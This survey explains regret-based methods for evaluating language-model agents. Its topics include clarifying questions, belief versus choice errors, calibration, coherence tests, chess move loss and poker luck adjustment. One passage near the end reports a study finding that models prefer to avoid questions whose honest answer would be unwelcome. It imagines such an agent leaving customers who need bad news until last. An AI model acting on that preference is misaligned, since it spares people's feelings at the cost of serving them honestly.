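GPT 4.1 and Llama 4 Scout identify the intent equally often, but Scout scores 0.22 lower. About half of that gap comes from extra tokens and half from penalties. Scout's normalised regret is 0.97, which means it does almost no better by asking questions than by answering immediately. K2Think V2 identifies the right intent in about three-quarters of runs, but it uses around 40 times as many tokens as GPT 4.1, and the deduction for those tokens is many times larger than the reward.

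GPT 4.1 has slightly lower regret than Gemini 3.1 Pro but higher normalised regret. This can happen because the benchmark normalises each request's regret separately before averaging. Suppose asking can gain 0.8 on one request and 0.2 on another. Agent X loses 0.4 on the first and nothing on the second, for an average regret of 0.2 and an average normalised regret of 0.25. Agent Y loses nothing on the first and 0.2 on the second. Its average regret is only 0.1, but its average normalised regret is 0.5, because it lost everything it could have gained on the second request.

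Requests with few possible meanings leave less to gain over guessing, since a guess is right half the time with two meanings but only a tenth of the time with ten. So the reversal would appear if more of Gemini's losses fell on requests with many meanings. The gap in raw regret is too small to rely on anyway. Adding each model's regret to its reward should give the same planner score, but it gives 0.996 for GPT 4.1 and 0.998 for Gemini, a discrepancy as large as the gap.

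Models that score alike with a cooperative user can score differently with a less helpful one. Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick both earned a reward of about 0.565 with a cooperative user. Qwen's reward fell to 0.433 when the simulated user gave vague replies and to 0.400 when it sometimes contradicted itself, while Maverick's fell to 0.529 and 0.490. In the contradictory case, Qwen asked more than twice as many questions as before, but its success rate dropped from 71% to 67%. Its normalised regret was 0.999, so it would have done about as well by guessing immediately. Maverick also asked more questions, but its success rate barely changed.

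Ta and colleagues also tested three models on product searches, where the user's request fits several products. The best, Llama 4 Maverick, had a normalised regret of 0.99, and Grok 4.1 Fast had 2.01.

### When to check a partner's work

Evaluators can calculate the value of a check exactly if they know all the odds. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with a partner who may fail. They built these from 74 blueprints, each of which fixes how the contributions combine and which actions are available. A scenario has three decisions, such as whether to delegate a job, test the partner, help or take over. The prompt states every probability and cost, so a program can list all possible courses of events and work backwards from the last decision. This method is called dynamic programming:

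Q\*(h, a) = E[cost now] + average over feedback o of V\*(h, a, o)

V\*(h) = min over a of Q\*(h, a)

Here h is the history so far, and V\*(h) is the lowest expected cost from that point on, which is zero after the third decision. Because Q\* and V\* are costs, regret is Q\*(h, a) − V\*(h). Normalised regret divides this by the difference in Q\* between the worst and best actions.

In one scenario, a partner has to do a small job of type X, then a job of type Y, then a large job of type X. For each job, the model can either delegate for free and risk a loss if the partner fails, or pay for a backup that guarantees success. The partner succeeds at the first job with probability 0.72. Failure costs 4, so delegating has an expected cost of 1.12, compared with 1.80 for the backup.

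Delegating the first job also shows whether the partner is good at X. After a success, delegating the last job costs 3.18 on average, which is 0.32 less than its backup fee of 3.50. After a failure, delegating costs 5.88 on average, so the model should pay for the backup. Success has a probability of 0.72, so this information saves 0.72 × 0.32 = 0.23 on average. Choosing the backup for the first job therefore has a regret of 0.91, of which 0.68 is the extra immediate cost and 0.23 is the value of the lost information.

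Chu and Huang tested seven models, each once per scenario:

| Model | Best action chosen | All three decisions right | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 3.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 5.2% |
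| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 8.0% |

Gemini chose the best action more often than DeepSeek, but its regret was three times as high, which suggests that its mistakes were worse. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a reply that the scoring program couldn't parse ended the run, so 82 of DeepSeek's 972 decisions never took place and added no regret.

The clearest weakness was buying tests that weren't worth their price. In 32 scenarios, the best first move was to test neither of the two partners, but Sonnet bought a test in 29 of them and Gemini in 26. Sol never did. Of the 108 unnecessary tests the models bought, 61 would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have improved the later decisions. In another case, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that saved only 0.046. Gemini then saw the partner pass and made the best choices for the rest of the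 run, so a grader looking only at the end would have missed the mistake. Haiku made the opposite mistake in 8 of 42 scenarios, where it skipped a worthwhile test.

The other main finding is that both models usually chose a small immediate saving over an action that would have revealed how reliable a partner was. Counting how often a model checks would miss this. In 15 scenarios, the informative action was the best first choice despite its slightly higher immediate cost. Sonnet chose the immediate saving in 14 of them and Haiku in all 15. In one scenario, two advisers each suggested a route. Reserving both routes saved 0.023 immediately, but it hid which adviser was right and raised the total expected cost by 0.60. Seven of the 15 scenarios had a matching version in which the model could buy an audit to get the same kind of information. Sonnet bought the audit in all seven, although it had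 not chosen the informative action in any of the seven original versions.

The prompts give the partner's odds, so these results measure how well models use known probabilities. They don't show whether Sol, which scored almost perfectly, could estimate a real colleague's reliability.

### When looking does harm

An agent can normally ignore what it learns, so free information should never make it worse off. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tests an exception using stories about time travel. The agent can go back and change one event, but it can't change anything it has already seen in a record. In one story, a dance troupe needs a dragon head that was probably left behind. The agent can go back and load it, unless it has looked at a photo that shows the head still in the hall. Looking at the photo cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%, a regret of 0.7.

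Across 30 such worlds, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the harmful record in 56% of runs and DeepSeek Flash in 4%. Sonnet's rate fell to 1% when every record had a note under it that reading it could make some changes impossible. Checking can also have side effects without time travel. For example, opening a message can send a read receipt, and some laboratory tests use up the sample.

### Which missing facts matter

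An agent with a limited number of questions also has to choose what to ask about. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave models 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles, in which a human or simulated operator knows facts that are missing from the records. For each fact, a solver calculated the regret of not knowing whether it holds:

Δ = min over plans x of max[loss of x if the fact doesn't hold, loss of x if it does]

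A plan's loss is 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if it can't be carried out. Δ is the worst loss the agent could still face with the safest plan. In a candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800. But the best blend is the same at either price, so Δ is zero and the agent has no reason to ask.

Δ also depends on what else the agent knows. In a task about shared rides, the 25-minute limit on each ride has a Δ of 0 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.141 for one that also knows every other hidden fact. An agent that judged each question on its own would see no reason to start by asking about the limit.

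Tang and colleagues paired many of the useful facts with similar-sounding ones that had a Δ of zero. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39–52% of the useful facts and 32–41% of the useless ones, so their questioning was only slightly better than indiscriminate. The strongest, GPT-6.1 Sol, had an average loss of 0.03 when told everything at the start and 0.60 when it had to ask. On the main set of large tasks, it asked about 11 questions per run and still learned only 37% of the useful facts.

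### Where the reference and the simulated user mislead

A reference planner is at best optimal within the benchmark's own model of the task. RegretBench's planner scores about 0.996 out of 1, so it must find the right intent almost every time with almost no penalty. It selects a variable directly, while a language model has to write a question and is penalized for every token, so even a model that always understood the user would show some regret. Because the planner's score is nearly constant, raw regret is close to 1 minus reward and ranks the models almost the same as reward does.

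The planner also treats all meanings as equally likely. Ta and colleagues removed requests with one overwhelmingly dominant meaning, but real users may still intend one meaning far more often than another. A model that correctly assumes the common meaning saves those users a question, but the benchmark counts its answer as premature.

The token price also affects the ranking. GPT 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are practically tied on reward at the benchmark's price. If they behaved the same way at half that price, Gemini would lead by 0.013, and at double the price GPT 4.1 would lead by 0.026. If tokens were free, K2Think V2 would score about 0.3 instead of −4.24. Ta and colleagues do not state the price they used, so readers can't judge whether it matches the value of a user's time. They note that an extra confirmation may be worthwhile when the stakes are high.

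Ta and colleagues acknowledge that the program that interprets questions can also mark a useful one as unsupported, in which case the model is penalized and gets no information. This is especially likely when a question covers two details at once, although combining them may be a sensible way to save the user a turn.

Simulated users differ from people in ways that change agents' scores. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same customer-service tasks. The simulated users volunteered more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones.

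Tang and colleagues measured the effect on asking and recovery separately, using one agent on 22 tasks. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of human operators' replies left out the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated operator. The agent's first plan was unworkable in 33% of sessions with people and 48% with the simulator. After revisions, these figures fell to 7.6% and 6.1%. They then built a simulator based on the human replies. It left out the correcting fact 48% of the time, and its replies were about twice as close to people's across 11 measures as the ordinary simulator's were, though about 1% of its answers were wrong or invented.

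## Separating mistaken beliefs from poor choices

Suppose an agent can act on a claim that is true with probability 0.7. Acting yields +1 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false, while abstaining yields 0. Acting yields 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, so an agent that abstains has a regret of 0.4.

Now suppose two agents abstain. The first believes the probability is only 0.4. If that were right, acting would lose 0.2 on average, so its choice makes sense given its belief. The second correctly believes the probability is 0.7 and abstains anyway. Their regret is equal, but they need different fixes. The first needs better evidence or inference, and might have benefited from asking someone first. The second already has the right probability but doesn't use it, so better evidence would not help.

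### Splitting regret in two

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate the two causes by asking a model for a probability in one conversation and an action in another. An evaluator who knows the true probability can then compare three actions: the best one, the one the model took, and the one that would have been best if the model's stated probability were right. If L(a) is the expected loss of action a under the true probability, then

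total regret = L(action taken) − L(best action)

belief regret = L(action the stated belief implies) − L(best action)

choice regret = L(action taken) − L(action the stated belief implies)

The last two add up to the first. Here are the two agents from the example, with a third that believes 0.4 but acts:

| Agent | Stated probability | Action | Belief regret | Choice regret | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
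| First | 0.4 | Abstain | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.7 | Abstain | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.4 | Act | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

The third agent's choice regret is negative because its action was better than the one its stated belief implied. Either two mistakes cancelled out, or the agent used a better probability than the one it reported.

A wrong belief adds no regret unless it changes which action looks best. An agent that put the probability at 0.95 would be badly overconfident, but it would still act, which is the right choice. Belief regret therefore depends on the decision, so a fair test needs decisions with different stakes.

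Sun and colleagues gave models a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no outcome, followed by a new case. The models had to estimate the chance of a positive outcome and, separately, label the new case positive or negative under nine different pairs of error costs. The model should choose the positive label when the probability is at least

threshold = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

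If a false positive costs 7 and a false negative costs 3, the threshold is 0.7. The nine thresholds ran from 0.1 to 0.9. For each one, the researchers divided regret by the largest loss possible, and then they averaged the results. With three features, some of the figures were:

| Model and reasoning setting | Total regret | Belief regret | Choice regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, minimal | 0.042 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
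| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, high | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.5, none | 0.029 | 0.007 | 0.022 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| Llama 4 Scout, with reasoning | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.007 |

At minimal reasoning, Gemini's probability estimates were nearly as good as at high reasoning, but it often picked the wrong label given the costs. More reasoning removed almost all of this choice regret. GPT-5.5 without reasoning and Llama 4 Scout had the same total regret, but one needs help accounting for costs and the other needs help estimating probabilities. A developer who saw only the total would miss this difference.

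### What the two parts can hide

The remaining belief regret of 0.005 may not reflect a mistake. In the benchmark, the chance of a positive outcome depends only on how many features are present, but the prompt omits this. A model could reasonably use only past cases with exactly the same features as the new one. When Sun and colleagues used that method to calculate the correct probability, the regret of Gemini at high reasoning and GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning fell to about zero.

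Choice regret is ambiguous too, because a model may form one probability when asked for an estimate and another when asked for a decision. To test this, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 its own stated probabilities and asked only for the labels. At medium reasoning, the share of labels that matched the probabilities rose from 98.4% to 100%, so the few earlier mismatches probably came from using a different probability. Without reasoning, it rose only from 87.0% to 87.7%. This suggests that the model had trouble weighing the costs, although it may also have ignored the probabilities it was given.

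Training results also suggest that estimating probabilities and choosing actions are partly separate skills. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to decide whether to issue hail warnings. Rewarding accurate probabilities cut belief regret by 0.125. Total regret fell by 0.111 when the model made its decision in the same conversation as its estimate, but by only 0.024 when it decided in a separate conversation. Rewarding good decisions cut total regret by 0.184 in separate conversations, but belief regret by only 0.020.

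### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Outside synthetic tests, nobody knows the true probability of a single claim. Evaluators can instead collect many claims and compare the stated probabilities with what turned out to be true. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the claims it rates at 0.7 are true. Discrimination is how well it separates true claims from false ones by giving the true ones higher probabilities. The Brier score reflects both:

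Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and lower scores are better. Suppose three forecasters, A, B and C, rate the same ten claims, five of which are true. B and C divide the claims into the same two groups of five. The first group has four true claims, and the second has one.

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
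|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 for every claim | 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| B | 0.8 for the first group, 0.2 for the second | 0 | 80% | 0.16 |
| C | 1.0 for the first group, 0.6 for the second | 0.30 | 80% | 0.26 |

Calibration error here is the average gap between the stated probability and the share of claims that were true. Discrimination is the chance that a random true claim gets a higher probability than a random false one, with ties counting as half. C separates true claims from false ones as well as B does, but is so overconfident that its Brier score is slightly worse than A's.

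A well-calibrated agent can still make poor choices, for two reasons. First, calibrated probabilities can be uninformative. If each claim offers the +1 or −1 bet, an agent that acts on B's probabilities takes the five bets in the first group and earns 4 − 1 = 3. A is just as well calibrated, but its probabilities give no reason to prefer one claim to another. Second, an agent can fail to act on its probabilities. An agent that states B's probabilities but abstains from every bet earns nothing, even though its calibration and Brier score are as good as B's.

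The Brier score is related to the losses that result from decisions. Suppose a false positive incurs a loss of τ and a false negative a loss of 1 − τ, so it is best to treat a case as positive when its probability exceeds τ. The Brier score is then twice the average loss of someone who applies this rule to the stated probabilities, with all thresholds from 0 to 1 weighted equally. This makes it a sensible summary when nobody knows what decisions the probabilities will inform. If an agent faces only one threshold, however, relying on the forecaster with the better Brier score may lead to larger losses.

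Calibration also helps people predict when an agent will fail, which is one part of reliability.

### Models that ignore their own confidence

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models act on the confidence they state. A model could answer a question or abstain. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one lost λ points, and abstaining scored 0. Answering with confidence c is worth c − λ(1 − c) on average, so a model should answer only if

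c ≥ λ/(1 + λ)

With a penalty of 1 the confidence threshold is 0.5, and with a penalty of 10 it is 0.91. If a model is 80% confident and answers at a penalty of 10, its expected score is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so its regret is 1.2. Wang and colleagues divide this by 1 + λ, here 11, to get a normalised regret of 0.11, which equals the distance between the model's confidence and the threshold.

They tested ten models with penalties of up to 100. The models kept answering almost every question, and on the two harder sets of questions their normalised regret rose with the penalty. Their stated confidence hardly changed. These are some results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more:

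| Model | Calibration error | Choices that fit its confidence | Actual score | Score if it had followed its confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.066 | 42% | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 0.070 | 16% | −0.107 | 0.002 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.089 | 16% | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.089 | 0.5% | −0.274 | 0.000 |

The scores are also divided by 1 + λ. All four models were fairly well calibrated, but they lost points by answering when their confidence was too low. A simple program that compared the stated confidence with the threshold would have avoided these losses.

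The models were asked for their best answer, which might have discouraged them from abstaining, but adding an instruction to abstain when not confident made almost no difference. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5.5 followed its own estimates much more closely in the labelling test, but its instructions there were to choose the label with the lower expected loss, so the comparison does not show that newer models are better at following their own estimates.

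The regret in this study assumes that the model's stated confidence is correct, so it leaves out belief errors. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, Qwen3-Next ranked first of the ten models on this measure under high penalties, with a normalised regret of 0.025. Its average confidence was 0.935 and its calibration error 0.816, so it was very confident in answers that were nearly always wrong. Its decisions to answer were consistent with that confidence, but its average score was −0.79. It would have scored −0.37 even if it had followed its confidence perfectly.

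### Losses that begin in memory

An agent's belief may be wrong because of an earlier choice about what to remember. Agents on long tasks often keep a short written note and discard the full history. If the note leaves out a fact, the agent lacks it at every later decision, including any that depend on it.

Shen and Li (2026), in *Decision-Sufficient State Representations*, measure this by giving the same agent three different inputs: the full history, the note it actually had, and the best note of the same length that someone could have written in hindsight. The loss with each input is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the agent gives to the right action. The extra loss from relying on the actual note has two parts:

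budget loss = loss with best hindsight note − loss with full history

write-time regret = loss with actual note − loss with best hindsight note

Suppose the agent gives the right action a probability of 0.90 with the full history, 0.85 with the hindsight note and 0.30 with the actual note. The budget loss is ln(0.90/0.85) = 0.06 and the write-time regret is ln(0.85/0.30) = 1.04. The agent would therefore gain much more from choosing better facts for the note than from writing a longer one.

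Shen and Li used text-based cooking games in which an agent has to remember the recipe and where things are. With the full history, the agent won 97.8% of games. It did at least as well with an ideal note of about 47 tokens listing the relevant facts. But when a language model wrote the notes, with a limit of 128 tokens, the agent won between 0% and 11% of games, depending on the prompt and the delay before it needed the facts. Almost all the loss was write-time regret, which averaged 0.61 when the agent needed a fact within four steps and at least 1.87 when the delay was ten steps or more.

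Training the writer raised the success rate by 7 percentage points when the agent needed the facts soon, but did not reliably raise it after long delays. This is probably because a fact has to survive every rewrite of the note. If each rewrite keeps a fact with probability 0.95, the fact has only a 13% chance of surviving 40 rewrites, so the reward for keeping it in any one rewrite is small.

The hindsight note is an imperfect standard because the researchers generated only eight candidates and kept the one that gave the right action the highest probability. The ideal list of facts did even better, so its write-time regret was negative. The writer and the agent both used a small 4-billion-parameter model, so larger models may lose less.

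### Finding a robot's first unrepaired error

Physical tasks add another possible cause of failure, because a robot can correctly decide to pick up a cup and then drop it. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose AI models as controllers of a simulated kitchen robot. In each of ten tasks, the robot had to discover something hidden, such as which drawer held an object or what was written under a mug. The best model succeeded in only 24% of attempts.

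The researchers listed every requirement that a failed attempt had not met and traced each one back to the earliest error that the robot never repaired. They used four categories:

| Cause | Meaning | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | The robot never uncovered a fact it needed | 39% | 38% | 41% |
| Wrong decision | The evidence was in view, but the robot acted against it or didn't use it | 25% | 34% | 29% |
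| Disturbed scene | An action worked but spoiled something else | 13% | 7% | 12% |
| Failed action | The action was right but the robot carried it out badly | 23% | 21% | 19% |

If a robot had to fetch three objects but never found one of them and dropped another on the way, half of the failure would count as missing evidence and half as a failed action.

Two other experiments support the finding that physical skill was not the main problem. When the researchers tested individual skills and supplied the hidden information, the three models succeeded 80%, 81% and 72% of the time. Opus did as well as Astra on these tests, although Astra completed 1.7 times as many of the full tasks. When objects started out of view or under a cover, success fell by 8 to 10 points, and all the extra failures were in the missing-evidence category.

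These categories do not separate mistaken beliefs from poor choices. Missing evidence leaves an agent with a poor belief, but the cause is often a poor choice to stop looking. When a needed object stayed hidden in a drawer or box, its hiding place had typically appeared in the robot's camera images five or more times. The wrong-decision category also includes both kinds of error, because Liu and colleagues count evidence as available if it appeared in any camera image. A robot that misreads a label and one that reads it correctly but uses the wrong bin both fall into this category, even though only the second had the right belief.

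### Tests that need no correct answer

Most of the methods so far require a true probability, an outcome or a known right action. Coherence tests don't, because they only check whether an agent's answers are consistent with each other. One such test compares a model's decision to answer or abstain with its stated confidence. These tests are useful when outcomes arrive late, as with Helzner's insurance claims.

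One test is to check whether an agent's preferences are cyclic. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 to swap an item for one it prefers. It starts with A, pays 1 to swap it for C, pays 1 to swap C for B, and pays 1 to swap B for A. It has A again but is 3 poorer, and a trader could repeat this cycle, which economists call a money pump, indefinitely.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests whether a model's choices form a cycle by asking it to choose between each pair in a set of three options. It asks each question twice, with the order of the options swapped, and its score is the share of sets without a cycle. An agent that flipped a coin for each pair would avoid a cycle 75% of the time, so a score of 75% would not be evidence of coherence.

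Because models choose partly at random, an occasional cycle may be noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) therefore uses a test that allows for randomness. If a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The study found significant violations in every model and dataset it tested, and a single ranking with random noise could not explain them.

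Cycles may be rarer in simpler choices. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their return and risk, and found almost no cycles. But moving an option to a different position, or adding a clearly worse third option, could change the strength of a preference. This would alter the choice only when two options were nearly equal, and choosing the wrong one then usually makes little difference.

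Revealed-preference tests apply the same idea to spending. Suppose a shopping agent has a budget of 10. When apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2, it buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. When the prices are reversed, it buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. Each time it spent 10, although the other basket would have cost only 8. Each purchase therefore implies that the agent prefers the basket it bought to the other one, so no consistent set of preferences explains both.

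In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) explains that a set of such choices passes the full test exactly when a single goal could account for all of them. A common measure of how badly an agent fails is how far its budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear. In the example, they disappear once each budget falls below 8, so the agent scores 0.8 out of 1. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 in a 2023 study, but notes that the study used only two goods and relatively few budgets. More goods and budgets would give an agent more chances to contradict itself.

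Stated probabilities can be incoherent too. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's stock returns. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to either one, although the first two add up to only 0.7833. Someone who could bet at these odds could buy the two separate bets, sell the combined one and keep 0.033 whatever happened.

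A set of bets that guarantees a profit against a model is called a Dutch book, and the size of the profit measures how incoherent the model's probabilities are. The average profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 against GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 against Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores were much closer together, between 0.197 and 0.216, although the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

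### Why coherent choices can still be bad

A coherent agent can have absurd beliefs or bad goals. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. A customer-service agent that always chooses the quickest way to close a ticket is also coherent, even if it fails to help many customers.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found signs of this in a study of 20 models. Each model chose between pairs of questions and then had to answer the one it picked. More capable models had fewer cyclic preferences. The trend was partly due to some weaker models favouring whichever option was in a certain position, but it remained after the researchers excluded the models with the strongest position bias. On a second set of tasks, taken from real occupations, the trend was no longer significant after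 the same exclusion.

All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. The average effect implies that a model choosing between two otherwise similar questions would pick the one with the unwelcome answer only about 14% of the time. The models themselves labelled the questions, and choosing another question is not the same as answering dishonestly. But if an agent with this preference decided which customers to help first, it could consistently leave those who needed bad news until last and still pass every coherence test.

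A coherence test could catch the earlier agent that believed 0.7 and abstained, but only if the test compared the agent's probability with its choice. The agent that believed 0.4 and abstained would pass, because detecting its mistake requires comparing its belief with the world. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues that compared language models' stated probabilities with their decisions and found that the probabilities did not fully explain the decisions.

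## Removing luck from scores in poker and chess

Coherence tests can show that an agent's choices conflict, but not how much worse a choice was than the best alternative. In chess and poker, evaluators can often measure this difference because some programs play far better than the agents under test. Chess has no dice or hidden cards, so an engine (a program that searches ahead and evaluates positions) can score each move directly. In poker, the cards add a great deal of luck, which evaluators first have to subtract from the results.

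### The price of a chess move

An engine evaluates a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. An evaluation of +150 means that a player is ahead by the equivalent of one and a half pawns. The centipawn loss of a move is how far it lowers the evaluation, seen from the side of the player who made it:

centipawn loss = max(0, evaluation before the move − evaluation after it)

This is the regret of a single decision, with the engine as the reference policy. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) caps the loss at 1,000 per move and assigns an illegal move the full 1,000 because it forfeits the game.

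The same loss can matter a lot or very little, depending on the position. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, therefore convert evaluations into winning chances with a formula from the chess site Lichess:

winning chance = 100% / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns))

| Evaluation before and after | Centipawn loss | Winning chance before and after | Chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to −300 | 300 | 50.0% to 24.9% | 25.1 points |
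| +900 to +600 | 300 | 96.5% to 90.1% | 6.4 points |

Lichess calls a loss of 10 points an inaccuracy, 20 a mistake and 30 a blunder. The first move in the table is a mistake. The second gets no label, because a player who is six pawns ahead should still win easily.

Neither centipawns nor winning chances are always the better unit. Pleiss and colleagues prefer centipawns because this unit still separates good moves from bad ones when one side is far ahead. Winning chances relate more directly to the result of the game, but the formula is the same for every player, so it overestimates the chances of a model that often fails to win won positions. Both units also depend on the engine's evaluation, which can be wrong because chess is unsolved and can change if the engine searches deeper, although such errors are small compared with those of most language models.

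Using a language model to score the moves instead would not work well. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) found that models without an engine could not reliably tell sound moves from mistakes. Accuracy alone would hide this weakness because 224 of their 265 test moves were sound, so a commentator who approved every move would be right 84.5% of the time without catching any mistakes.

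### What wins and losses hid

Kolasani and colleagues had language models play 30 games each against an opponent that picks legal moves at random. Models without special training in reasoning won only 0.7% of their games on average. They lost 71.9% of games because they failed to give a valid action in the required format, and the random player checkmated them in only 2.8%.

For reasoning models, by contrast, the results hid blunders. The random player never checkmated any of them, so all their losses also came from format errors. Yet o4-mini at low reasoning effort blundered on 11.2% of its moves, and a random opponent rarely punishes a blunder.

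| Share of moves | o4-mini, medium effort | o4-mini, low effort | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine's best move | 19.5% | 10.8% | 4.1% |
| Inaccuracies | 4.0% | 5.5% | 13.4% |
| Mistakes | 1.1% | 3.5% | 8.7% |
| Blunders | 4.2% | 11.2% | 31.3% |

In the first row, o4-mini at medium effort found the engine's first choice on fewer than one move in five, but about 70% of its moves were neither the best nor bad enough to be labeled. Many positions have several good moves, so counting every departure from the engine's choice as an error would greatly overstate the model's mistakes.

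A full game also mixes well-known openings with positions nobody has seen before. Pleiss and colleagues tested models on these separately by asking for a single move in each of 1,500 positions. A third were familiar positions that had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, a third came from ten random moves by each side, and a third came from placing pieces on the board at random. These are the results for two of the models, with as little reasoning as their settings allowed. The figures for legal moves can be calculated from the other two rows, because each illegal move counts as 1,000.

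| Model | Measure | Familiar | Random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Average centipawn loss | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| | Illegal moves | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| | Average loss on legal moves | 12 | 136 | 439 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Average centipawn loss | 35 | 434 | 830 |
| | Illegal moves | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| | Average loss on legal moves | 13 | 318 | 392 |

In familiar positions, Claude's average loss is more than twice Gemini's, but almost all of the difference comes from illegal moves. When both models gave legal moves, they played about equally well. In positions with randomly placed pieces, 40% of Claude's answers reached a length limit, and most of the resulting failures count as illegal moves. Excluding those answers, 54.3% of its moves were still illegal.

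The rules of chess are the same in every position, so Pleiss and colleagues treat the rise in illegal moves as their best evidence that the models rely on familiar patterns. The fall in move quality is weaker evidence, because the random positions may be harder. More reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss by 72%, to 12 in familiar positions and 299 in positions with randomly placed pieces. Neither study includes the leading models of December 2026, which may do much better.

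### Subtracting luck with a control variate

Suppose a poker player risks 100 to win 100, with an 80% chance of winning, and loses. The bet gains 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 on average, but the result was −100, so luck contributed −160. Subtracting the luck gives −100 + 160 = 60. If the player had won, luck would have contributed +40, and subtracting it would also give 60.

This is an example of a control variate, a quantity whose average is known and which tends to rise and fall with the result. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, give the general formula:

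adjusted result = result − c × (w − average of w)

Here w is the control variate and c is a constant, which is 1 in this example. The better w tracks the result, the more noise it removes. With the best choice of c, a correlation of 0.95 between w and the result removes about 90% of the variance.

In the example, w was the exact value of the hand after the last card. In a real game, the evaluator usually has only an estimate. Suppose the estimates are 70 for a winning card and −50 for a losing one. Their average is 0.8 × 70 − 0.2 × 50 = 46. After a loss, the luck is −50 − 46 = −96, so the adjusted result is −100 + 96 = −4. After a win, it is 100 − 24 = 76. These are the results for several sets of estimates:

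| Estimates for a win and a loss | Adjusted result after a win | Adjusted result after a loss | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 100 | −100 | 60 | 80 |
| 100 and −100 (exact) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 70 and −50 (rough) | 76 | −4 | 60 | 32 |
| −50 and 70 (backwards) | 124 | −196 | 60 | 128 |

The average is always 60. Whatever the estimates are, the difference between w and its own average is zero on average, so subtracting it doesn't change the average score. Bad estimates only make the score noisier. The evaluator must know the exact probability of each card, so the same method would work in any benchmark that creates its own random events with known probabilities, such as a simulated tool that fails 10% of the time.

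### AIVAT step by step

Most research on poker agents uses heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. Two players each hold two private cards and share five face-up cards that appear in stages. At each stage, they can bet any amount up to all they have. Researchers measure results in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand) won per 100 hands, and a strong professional wins about 5.

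Luck is so large in this game that a program called Claudico lost to four professionals by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, over 80,000 hands, and the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *AIVAT*, describe this match and propose a method for getting more out of each hand. AIVAT, the action-informed value assessment tool, needs the full strategy of at least one player. In a benchmark, this is the reference player that the agent faces. The calculation has four steps:

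1. List every pair of private cards the reference player could have held. Average the agent's result over them, weighting each pair by how likely the reference player was to hold it and act as it did. The agent could not see these cards, so it would have acted the same way.
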